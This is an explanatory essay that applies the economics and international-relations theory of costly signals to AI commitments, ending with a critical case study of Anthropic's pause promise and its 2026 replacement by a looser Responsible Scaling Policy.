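# Tying hands, sinking costs, installment costs and reducible costs as signals in AI policy

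## What a costly signal is and the four ways to pay for one

A costly signal is an act that informs an observer because one kind of actor would find it too costly to perform. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers and buyers cope with claims they cannot check. Scholars of international relations then used it to explain how governments come to believe one another's threats and promises. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI, where companies promise to test their models before release, governments promise to keep human judgment in the use of weapons, and rivals have to decide how far to believe such promises. The literature describes four kinds of cost that can make a promise credible: tied-hands, sunk, installment and reducible costs.

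Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems. One plans to hold back a dangerous model until it is safe, and the other plans to sell whatever it has as soon as it can. Both announce that they take safety seriously. Each company is a sender, and whoever must decide whether to believe it (a competitor, a regulator, a foreign government) is the receiver. The sender's type is what it privately wants or is willing to do, here careful or careless, and the receiver cannot see it. An announcement that costs the sender nothing, whether it is true or false, is cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, gives private diplomatic assurances as the standard example.

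Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to either developer, and that the receiver will trust any developer that delays its next model by six months. The delay costs the careful developer 6, since it would have spent much of that time on testing anyway. It costs the careless developer 14, because its whole plan depends on reaching the market first. Delaying would leave the careful developer 4 better off and the careless one 4 worse off, so only the careful one delays. The receiver can then tell which type each developer is by whether it delays. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently.

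If the delay costs both developers 6, each gains 4 by delaying, so both delay and the receiver cannot tell which one is careful. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike. Raising the cost to 14 for both does not help, because then neither delays and the receiver still learns nothing. The signal works only when the value of trust is above the careful developer's cost and below the careless developer's. If trust were worth 20, the careless developer would delay as well.

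A credible signal must therefore be one that would be costly for a dishonest sender, but it may cost an honest sender nothing. Yoder (2026) makes this point about states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. The signal also need not separate honest senders from dishonest ones perfectly. If nine in ten careful developers and three in ten careless ones would delay, a receiver who initially thought the two types equally likely should put the chance that a delaying developer is careful at 75 percent.

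### From job markets to international crises

The reasoning comes from labor economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. One group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. It makes neither group more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so the threshold must be above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, and the employer is correct to believe that educated workers are more productive.

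Two features of the model matter for AI promises. First, signaling can be wasteful. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after the cost of their education, so both groups are worse off than without the signal. Second, the receiver has to be looking for the signal. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Spence's Nobel prize, describes another equilibrium in which employers see no meaning in education and pay everyone the average wage. Nobody then has a reason to study, so nothing corrects the employers' belief. Likewise, an AI company that delays a model bears the cost without sending a signal if its audience reads nothing into delays.

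Spence took the word "signals" from Robert Jervis's 1970 book on images in international relations, and his idea was later applied in that field. Quek (2020) traces this history in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. In 1976 Spence distinguished two kinds of market signal. The first is an activity whose cost varies with the quality of the seller's product, however the buyer responds. The second, which Spence called a contingent contract, depends on the buyer being able to observe the quality later. For example, a warranty costs a maker of shoddy goods far more than a maker of sound ones, but only once the goods start to fail.

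Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, adapted the pair to foreign policy. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to be penalized later if they do not follow through. The penalty is usually an audience cost, the punishment that voters or allies inflict when a leader breaks a public commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between signaling and commitment. Money already spent may reveal what a government wants, but unlike a future penalty, it does not change what the government would gain by breaking its word.

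### Two questions, four forms

Nearly all later work on costly signals in international relations used only Fearon's two forms. In a 2021 paper in the *American Political Science Review*, Quek asked whether the list was complete. Fearon's forms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Each of these has two possibilities, so there are four combinations, and the literature had named only two.

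| | The cost does not depend on whether the sender keeps its word | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

A company that promises not to release its next model until outside experts have tested it could back that promise in any of the four ways.

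- *Tied-hands cost.* The chief executive makes the promise in public, so that customers and staff will leave if the model ships untested. The company pays nothing if it keeps its word.
- *Sunk cost.* The company holds back a model it has already finished and loses six months of sales. That revenue is gone whatever it does with the next model.
- *Installment cost.* The company signs a binding five-year contract to fund the testers. The payments fall due each year, whether or not it waits for their results.
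- *Reducible cost.* The company deposits a large sum with a third party, which returns the money if the next model goes through testing and keeps it otherwise.

A broken promise leaves the company poorer under both the public pledge and the deposit. But the company has already paid the deposit, so the penalty doesn't depend on anyone being willing to punish it later, as it does with the pledge. Lost sales and a five-year contract also differ in timing. The company can't recover the lost sales, but the contract's payments are still to come, so a receiver has to judge whether the company will keep making them.

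A sender pays the same sunk or installment cost whether or not it turns out to be honest, so these signals work only if the cost already differs between types of sender. In the delay example, the careless developer paid 14 and the careful one 6 because the careless one had built its business on speed. The signals in the right-hand column of the table have the advantage of not needing such a difference beforehand, because their cost depends on what the sender does later. Two companies with identical finances can make the same deposit, and the one that keeps its promise gets the money back. Quek draws a similar line between signals whose benefit rests on the sender's preferences alone and those whose benefit also rests on its behavior.

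### Most signals mix the forms

The four forms are ideal types, and pure examples are rare. Quek's main illustration is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, which signals a willingness to defend the ally. Construction is a sunk cost. Guarding the weapons, maintaining them and paying the specialists are installment costs, and so is the continuing risk of an accident. The installment costs are substantial. Quek reports that fitting out existing airbases to hold the weapons cost $384 million in total, and estimates that the upkeep of a single NATO base costs about $260 million a year. When a government announces a base, it takes on future costs but has not yet sunk any.

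Military mobilization, the textbook case of a sunk cost, also ties a state's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilizing its army regardless of the outcome, but that mobilizing also improves its chances in a war, which makes backing down less attractive. In Slantchev's model, which combines both effects, a state may bluff in equilibrium, which does not happen in the models with only one kind of cost.

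AI commitments can be broken down in the same way. When a company opens a safety laboratory, the building and the computers are sunk costs and the salaries are installments. The press conference creates a tied-hands cost if the company promised to follow the laboratory's advice. If the laboratory's tools later make careful releases cheaper, part of the original outlay is reducible. Any of these can fail without the others, which a receiver will miss if it treats the laboratory as a single "investment in safety". For example, the company may lay off the researchers in a bad year although the building still stands, or it may keep them on and ignore them.

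### Threats and promises

Scholars built most of this theory to explain threats. A government that threatens war over a disputed territory wants to show resolve, meaning that it is willing to carry out the threat. It has to distinguish itself from a bluffer that would back down. Most AI commitments, however, are promises. The sender wants to show restraint, meaning that it is willing to refrain from harm it could do, and it has to distinguish itself from a bluffer that would do the harm once it had the chance.

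Patell and Guest therefore reverse the definitions. Fearon's tied-hands cost falls on a leader who backs down from a fight, while theirs falls on a state that uses an AI advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a program of bomb shelters, which benefits the builder only if war comes. Patell and Guest look instead for costs that a state would recover by leaving its rivals alone. The table still applies after this change, but the evidence gathered under it is harder to apply, since even Quek's experiments asked people to judge a threat of war.

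Restraint may also be harder to signal than resolve. One reason, in Yoder's account, is that signaling restraint costs an honest sender more. A resolved state can stake its reputation on a threat at no cost, because it intends to carry the threat out, and any weapons it buys as a signal will be useful in the fight. A peaceful state that cuts its forces to prove its intentions becomes more vulnerable to every other state. Honest senders of reassurance therefore tend to send weaker signals, which are easier to copy. The careful developer in the delay example has the same problem, because part of its cost of 6 may be ground lost to competitors that did not wait.

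Growing power makes reassurance even harder. A rising state that threatens to fight will be more willing to do so later, when it is stronger, whereas a rising state that behaves well may be doing so only because it is still weak. The motives of a state trying to reassure a rival are also harder to read. Yoder notes that each side in a dispute gains by saying honestly which issue it cares about most, since that is where it wants concessions. A state trying to reassure has the opposite incentive, and will blame any unfriendly act on an issue its rival considers minor.

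Audience costs may also be weaker for promises than for threats, since a hawkish public has little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which broken assurances carried smaller audience costs than broken threats, or none at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. It is also unclear how far the problem extends to companies. An AI developer's engineers and customers may have wanted the promised caution for their own sake, and would then have good reason to resent its loss. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is difficult.

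### How the typology reached AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* brought Quek's four forms into the AI debate in October 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They were concerned about miscalculation, because private companies lead much of the work on AI, their motives may differ from those of the states they are based in, and rival governments could misread both. The report applied the four forms in case studies of military AI, the US government's advocacy of "democratic AI" (AI that respects human rights and privacy), and private companies' release of large language models. Daniels followed it in December with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Biden administration's executive order on AI, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023).

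CSET's list of the forms is close to Quek's. Tying hands means making public commitments before a foreign or domestic audience. Sunk costs are built in from the start, installment costs come due later, and reducible costs fall up front but can shrink with the sender's later actions. The wording for installment costs is loose, because a tied-hands cost also comes due later. The two differ in whether the sender still bears the cost if it keeps its word, which is Quek's other question.

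The report's general definition is a bigger problem because, read strictly, it covers only tied hands. It describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat, and CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* uses the same wording. But a sender incurs sunk and installment costs even if it keeps every promise, and it incurs a reducible cost before anyone knows whether it will. By this definition, a company that gave up six months of sales to show that it was careful would have sent no costly signal, since breaking its word afterwards would cost it nothing more.

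## Fearon's comparison of tying hands and sinking costs

A rival can learn something from a sunk cost even though that cost does not increase the penalty for breaking a promise. Fearon showed how by comparing sunk costs and tied hands in the same hypothetical crisis, changing only the circumstances in which the sender bears the cost. The crisis involves a threat of war, so the results need checking before anyone applies them to promises of restraint.

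### The game

A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a strip of territory. The defender values it at *v*, and the challenger has a value of its own. Each side knows its own value but only the range in which the other's might lie. Quek sets out the moves in an appendix:

1. The defender chooses a signal of size *m*, which may be zero.
2. The challenger sees *m* and decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the defender keeps the territory and the game ends.
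3. After a challenge, the defender either backs down and loses the territory, or fights. It wins with probability *p*, and the war costs it *c* whether it wins or loses.

The defender's payoffs depend on the kind of signal.

| What happens | Defender's payoff if *m* is a sunk cost | Defender's payoff if *m* is a tied-hands cost |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v* − *m* | *v* |
| Challenge, and the defender backs down | −*m* | −*m* |
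| Challenge, and the defender fights | *pv* − *c* − *m* | *pv* − *c* |

In the sunk-cost game, *m* might be money spent on an expensive show of force. In the tied-hands game, it might be the votes a president would lose by retreating after a public vow to fight. (Quek adds a version for reducible costs, in which a defender that fights recovers part of *m*.)

The challenger gets nothing if it stays away, the whole territory if the defender backs down, and the uncertain outcome of a war, minus its own war costs, if the defender fights. The signal does not appear in any of these payoffs, so it can influence the challenger only by changing what the challenger expects the defender to do.

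### When the defender fights

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. With a sunk cost, the defender fights if *pv* − *c* − *m* > −*m*. The signal *m* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *v* > *c*/*p*, so the amount the defender has spent on the signal does not affect whether it fights.

With tied hands, the defender fights if *pv* − *c* is greater than −*m*, or *v* > (*c* − *m*)/*p*. Here the signal, *m*, stays in the condition, so a larger signal lowers the value at which fighting becomes worthwhile.

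Suppose the defender has an even chance of winning (*p* = 0.5), war costs it 20, and the signal's cost is 10. After sinking the cost, it fights if it values the territory at more than 20/0.5 = 40. After tying its hands, it fights if it values the territory at more than (20 − 10)/0.5 = 20. Defenders with values between 20 and 40 therefore back down after sinking the cost but fight after tying their hands. For example, a defender with a value of 30 expects to lose 5 by fighting, not counting the signal. If it has already sunk 10, it expects to lose 15 in total by fighting and 10 by backing down, so it backs down. If it has staked 10 on a public vow, it expects to lose 5 by fighting and 10 by backing down, so it fights.

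### Why nobody bluffs

In this game, a defender bluffs if it sends the signal and then backs down when challenged. Fearon found that no defender bluffs in equilibrium with either kind of signal.

To see why, suppose half of all possible challengers want the territory enough to fight a war for it and will challenge whatever the defender does. The other half will stay away if they are sure that the defender would fight, so a fully convincing signal secures the territory half the time. For a defender with a value of 40, exactly at the threshold, the signal is worth 20. This is half of 40 plus nothing from the remaining cases, where war is worth 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0, the same as backing down. The signal is worth less than 20 to any defender with a lower value, so if it costs 20, no defender that would back down has a reason to send it. A defender with a value of 60 still does. It expects 30 from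 the cases in which it keeps the territory in peace and 5 from those in which it fights, which leaves 15 after subtracting the cost of the signal. Without the signal, every challenger would test it, and it would get only 10, the value of a certain war.

A signal of 10, half that size, would not be credible. If challengers believed it, a defender with a value of 30 would send it and then back down if challenged, since an even chance of keeping the territory is worth 15 to it. Challengers can work this out, and can also see that a defender willing to fight would have gained by spending the full 20. A defender that stops at 10 therefore looks unwilling to go further, and may only have revealed its weakness. Spending 30 would be a waste, because the challenger needs to know only whether the defender would fight, and 20 is enough to show that. Fearon wrote that defenders signal "all or nothing",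 a phrase that Slantchev quotes in *Military Threats*, a book on coercion that restates both games.

The argument relies on an assumption about how challengers interpret unexpected signals. The sunk-cost game has other equilibria, in which everyone expects a smaller signal and some bluffers send it. Fearon rules them out with a game-theoretic test called the intuitive criterion. Suppose a determined defender spends so much more than expected that no bluffer could gain by doing the same, even if it fooled every challenger open to persuasion. The challenger should then conclude that this defender will fight. Once challengers reason this way, determined defenders abandon the smaller signal and only bluffers still send it. Slantchev adds that some bluffing survives unless the most determined defenders value the territory highly enough to make the larger signal worth sending.

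Determined defenders lose less when they distinguish themselves from bluffers by tying hands than by sinking costs. In the example, an audience cost of 10 is too small to deter bluffing. If challengers believed the vow, a defender with a value of 16 would have an even chance of keeping 16 and an even chance of losing 10, for an average gain of 3. It would make the vow and break it if challenged, because it would lose 12 by fighting. But a defender that intends to fight never incurs the audience cost, so it can raise that cost without losing anything. Once the audience cost is above about 13.3, no defender gains by making the vow and breaking it. Defenders with values above 13.3 make the vow and would fight, and the rest make no vow.

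All this assumes that both sides know how large a convincing signal has to be. A challenger may not know how large a signal the defender could have sent, and so may take a small gesture for an honest one. States also bluff. Slantchev gives the example of Hitler's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936, when France gave way although German troops would have withdrawn if the French had resisted. Fearon listed as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not always seem to work in real crises.

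### Why tying hands pays better and raises the risk of war

Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. They do better because an honest sender incurs a sunk cost but never an audience cost. The defender with a value of 60 expected 15 from the sunk-cost signal. If it ties its hands instead, it faces the same even chance of peace or war without the sunk cost of 20, so it expects 35.

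Defenders that care less about the territory also gain from tying their hands. A defender that values the territory at 30 would not send the sunk-cost signal and would lose it to any challenger. If it ties its hands, it has an even chance of keeping the territory or fighting a war that leaves it 5 worse off, an average gain of 12.5. But this means that half the time it fights a war it would otherwise have avoided by giving way.

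If defenders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the 60 percent with values above 40 send the sunk-cost signal. Half of them meet a challenger willing to fight, so the chance of war is 30 percent. When defenders can tie their hands instead, about 87 percent do so, and the chance of war rises to 43 percent. The average defender's payoff rises from 13.5 to about 28. War is more likely overall because more defenders signal, not because each signal is more likely to lead to war.

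An episode in Slantchev's book shows how a commitment can be believed and still lead to war. In 1959 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had to disclose to Parliament his correspondence with China over the two countries' disputed border. He had presented the dispute as a matter of national honor and had falsely assured the public that the army could throw the Chinese out. By late that year he had in effect committed India not to negotiate. The Chinese government believed the commitment, gave up on talks and attacked in October 1962 because it preferred a war to the terms on offer.

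Some statistical evidence supports the claim that audience costs embolden the countries that have them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fitted a model of escalation to monthly records of disputes between states from 1993 to 2007. It estimated that raising a country's audience costs would encourage it to start disputes in 81 percent of directed pairs of countries (counting A against B separately from B against A). In 78 percent, the costs tied the country's hands, helping it to stand firm and make its opponent back down. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how leaders reason.

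The advantage to the sender is less certain. Özyurt's *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* shows formally that the ability to create higher audience costs can help or hurt a state, depending on the value of the prize relative to the cost of attacking, how likely the state seemed to stand firm at the outset, and how fast the costs build up. The speed matters because a leader may not be able to set the full audience cost at once, which the defender can do in the 1997 game. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, first published in 1994, treated a crisis as a contest of endurance in which the cost of backing down grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts.

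Slantchev also doubts that leaders can make the stake large enough, because voters' disappointment would have to make retreat worse than war. The penalty must also fall only on retreat. If voters would impose a penalty of 10 both for backing down and for fighting a costly war, the two penalties cancel and the threshold in the example returns to 40. Slantchev cites evidence that leaders who lose office after losing a war fare much worse than those who lose it without fighting.

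A government could go further and make retreat impossible, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico by running most of his ships aground so that his men could not sail back to Cuba. Slantchev finds no clear record of states using this tactic in crises. He reports that Snyder and Diesing expected to find many cases in their study of international crises but found no unambiguous one. Leaders prefer to keep the final decision open. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues more broadly that states avoid tying their hands because they value flexibility. Fearon's model leaves out the value of flexibility, since nothing happens between the signal and the challenge that could make a defender regret its vow.

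### Mobilization does both at once

Mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands. In Slantchev's 2005 model, both sides can raise forces, and only the challenger's value for the territory is private. If neither side gains by striking first, a side's chance of winning is its share of all the forces raised. Against an opponent with 10 units, a side that raises 30 units instead of 10 increases its chance of winning from one half to three quarters.

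In Fearon's game, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the fighting threshold *c*/*p* from 40 to about 27. Mobilization therefore commits the sender, as an audience cost does, but the sender has to pay for every unit of commitment.

This expense helps to explain why bluffing returns in Slantchev's model. An honest sender can raise audience costs without spending anything until no bluffer will match them, but may find it too expensive to mobilize enough troops to exclude every bluffer. The other side can also mobilize in reply. If both sides go from 10 units to 30, the odds are even again. Slantchev shows that a state may commit itself to fight without raising enough forces to break its opponent's commitment, leaving both sides preferring war to giving in. Peace may also require larger forces than war, because deterring an opponent can take more troops than fighting it.

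The mixed model weakens Fearon's ranking of the two signals. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, concludes that a sunk investment that also prepares a state for war can be a better signal than tied hands. Unlike an audience cost, an army still helps a defender when deterrence fails. *Military Threats* finds that military threats can carry a lower risk of war than other means of coercion, but are expensive enough that some leaders will decide it is easier to fight.

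### How an opponent can untie hands

According to Slantchev, one attraction of audience costs is that an opponent can do very little to stop a leader from creating them. But the opponent may be able to reduce them afterwards. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) studied a dispute in which one state ties its hands and the other tries to untie them. American respondents read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor, and then judged how a US leader had handled the situation. Quek found that an opponent can lower the cost of backing down by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, or framing retreat in terms of norms.

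A counterthreat, a reassurance or a norm gives the leader a way to justify retreat to voters. After a counterthreat, the leader can say that continuing had become too dangerous, and after a reassurance, that the danger had passed. A norm can make retreat look like the right thing to do.

In Fearon's game, suppose the challenger's reply reduces the defender's audience cost from 10 to 4. The threshold for fighting rises from 20 to (20 − 4)/0.5 = 32. A defender with a value of 30 would now lose 4 by backing down and 5 by fighting, so it backs down, and the challenger wins the territory without a war. A challenger that expects to be able to reduce the audience cost has less reason to respect the original vow, so a defender has to consider how much of that cost would remain after the challenger's reply.

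### From threats to promises

Suppose an AI developer promises to hold back a dangerous model, and a rival decides whether to trust the promise and slow down as well. The rival's trust is worth 10 to the developer. After the rival has slowed down, a careless developer could gain another 6 by releasing the model anyway. A careful developer would gain nothing by releasing it and keeps its word.

Sunk costs still don't affect the last decision, because a developer that has spent money to look careful gains just as much from a breach as one that has not. But Fearon's argument against bluffing no longer works. In the crisis, the defender that would fight also valued the territory most, so it could outspend the bluffer. With a promise, the careless developer gains more from trust than the careful one, because it can also profit from breaking the promise. It would accept a cost of up to 16 for a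 convincing signal, and the careful developer only up to 10. If the signal cost both the same, raising that cost would make the careful developer give up the signal first. A sunk cost can separate them only if the signal costs the careless developer more, by a margin larger than its gain from cheating. The six-month delay in the earlier example, which cost the careless developer 14 and the careful one 6, would no longer be enough. The careless developer would gain 10 from trust and 6 from the breach, for a net gain of 2.

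An honest sender still loses less by tying its hands than by sinking costs, but tied hands work differently for promises than for threats. A bluffed threat hurts the bluffer only if the receiver disbelieves it, while a false promise benefits the sender only if the receiver believes it. Suppose the penalty for release is 4. The careless developer makes the promise, wins the rival's trust, breaks its word and ends up with 10 + 6 − 4, or 12, which is more than the careful developer's 10. If the penalty is 8, the careless developer also promises, but it keeps its word because it would lose more than it gained from a breach. Both types promise in either case, so the rival can't tell from the promise which type it faces. The larger penalty still makes the promise reliable, because it changes what the careless developer will do. In the terms that Martin credits Fearon with clarifying, the promise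 is then a commitment and not a signal.

The receiver therefore has to judge whether the penalty is larger than the temptation and whether anyone would notice a breach. Everyone can see a state back down in Fearon's game, but a company may be able to secretly break a promise about testing or internal use. If outsiders would discover the breach only 30 percent of the time, a penalty of 8 becomes an expected penalty of 2.4, which is too small to stop the careless developer from cheating.

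Fearon's "all or nothing" result applies to AI developers in a weaker form. A careful developer should be willing to accept a large penalty that it never expects to incur, so one that insists on a small penalty looks suspicious. But it may have an honest reason, such as fear that its audience will punish it for a breach that did not happen, or that a rival will press ahead while its own promise still binds it.

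Tying hands is dangerous in a crisis because the audience cost makes defenders fight who would otherwise have given way. When developers promise restraint, this danger is largely reversed, since the penalty for breaking the promise holds back developers who would otherwise have gone ahead. The remaining danger is that the receiver overestimates the penalty and relaxes its precautions against a sender that will cheat.

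Threats and promises also differ in who gains from untying the sender's hands. The challenger in a crisis wants the defender to be free to retreat, but the receiver of a promise wants the sender to remain bound. The sender gains from loosening the promise, as does anyone who would profit from the breach, such as an investor waiting for a model release. They can use the same kinds of excuse that Quek studied. A developer can tell its staff and customers that a competitor has made restraint too dangerous, or that the risk was smaller than it had feared. If they accept this, the penalty for breaking the promise shrinks.

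## Tying hands in practice: public promises by AI companies and governments

A public promise about AI ties the sender's hands when it meets four conditions:

1. *A clear trigger.* The promise names an event that brings it into force, such as a test result, and both sides would agree on whether the event had happened.
2. *An outside observer.* Someone other than the sender can see a breach.
3. *An audience that punishes.* Customers, staff, voters, allies or a court would impose a cost larger than the gain from cheating.
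4. *No cheap rewrite.* The sender cannot avoid the penalty by changing the promise first.

In the earlier example, a careless developer gained 6 by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. Suppose its audience would impose a penalty of 30, but there is only a 50 percent chance that everyone agrees the trigger has been reached, and a 60 percent chance that outsiders notice the release. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9, which is still enough to deter the developer. But if it can withdraw the promise beforehand at a cost of 2, it will do so and release the model. The promise therefore deters the developer no more than the cost of withdrawing it would, however angry the audience would be if it were broken.

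In Fearon's crisis model, the challenge unmistakably triggers the commitment, but an AI company usually decides for itself, in private, whether its model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company, and eleven others had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called these numbered sets AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

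Many readers took this as a firm promise, and some staff encouraged them to. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and cited the company's commitment to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

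The trigger turned out to be less clear in practice. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it acknowledged that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and beyond largely undefined. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that its models had crossed the threshold.

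The policy also had little outside scrutiny, since Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, but outsiders learned of them because the company chose to disclose them.

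Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it could change at least the details with little penalty. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that the level 3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question depended little on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be correct, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated the level 3 safeguards and had to start meeting the standard, and it faced no visible penalty.

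The promise had an attentive audience, mostly people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One of them, Oliver Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Another, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. If he is right, Anthropic had already gained much of what it could from being believed.

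### Why Anthropic removed it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Safeguards it had promised to adopt by itself, such as security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promised to maintain its level 3 protections whatever its rivals did, and to go further in some cases if its rivals also did. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

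Anthropic gave three reasons: the evidence about dangerous capabilities was too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that the change was a U-turn.

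Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he never meant these policies to make responsible companies slow down alone, and that he had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defenses in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

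Karnofsky also argues that the promise was a poor test of a company's character. It would distort the planning of a company that cares about safety, while a company that made it only to look good would drop it as soon as it became burdensome. If so, the promise burdened careful companies more than careless ones, which is the opposite of what makes a signal informative.

He thinks weaker promises may change behavior more. In his account, the old policy worked best when the goal was ambitious but achievable, as with defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Those defenses needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal helped to secure it. He expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet the roadmap's goals. In the example above, a penalty of 5 that a company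 would actually incur deters it more than a penalty of 30 that it can avoid for 2.

Some early evidence supports this view. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, 2026. But the company chose a goal it was already moderately confident of reaching, and it judged its own success. Meeting such a goal is only weak evidence that it would keep a promise that threatened its business.

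### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's staff knew that if they declared a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was part of the process he is judging.

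Suppose a pause would cost a company 40, and the evidence on whether its model has crossed the threshold is ambiguous. If the company declares the threshold crossed, it loses 40 for certain. If it stays silent, it loses 100, but only if outsiders can later show that it should have spoken. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is 10. A promise of a longer pause would look stronger, but it would also make silence more attractive. The receiver would then be worse off than with no promise if it took the company's silence as evidence that the model was safe.

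This incentive would be weaker if someone else decided whether the threshold had been crossed, or if declaring it crossed had milder consequences. Anthropic mostly chose milder consequences. It can now report that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it, which should make its reports more honest, but less now follows from them. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

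The company also still defines the threshold itself. It has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, and Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on December 2, lists version 3.4 as the latest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, changed what counts as automated AI research. Under this version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress in AI is steady or slowing, even if the company estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate. Others could reasonably disagree, and some of the company's remaining commitments apply only once a model crosses this threshold.

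But Anthropic has not always stayed silent. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company activated part of the policy in November 2026, just before its shares began trading. If that meant declaring that a threshold had been crossed, it would support Karnofsky's claim that the company finds it easier to be candid when doing so no longer forces it to pause.

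### What the reversal cost

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but that it should be held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz similarly thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise, but concluded that it had broken commitments people had relied on. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the company had shown poor judgment in its early statements by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were.

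The sharper disagreement is over whether audiences should punish revisions at all. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated any loosening as dishonorable, and wanted them to judge each change on its merits. He argued that AI changes quickly, so a rigid promise may bind a company to something that does not help safety. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was how the promises were enforced. Both have a point, because companies face almost no penalty for rewriting their promises if audiences forgive every well-argued revision, but learn to promise less if audiences never forgive one.

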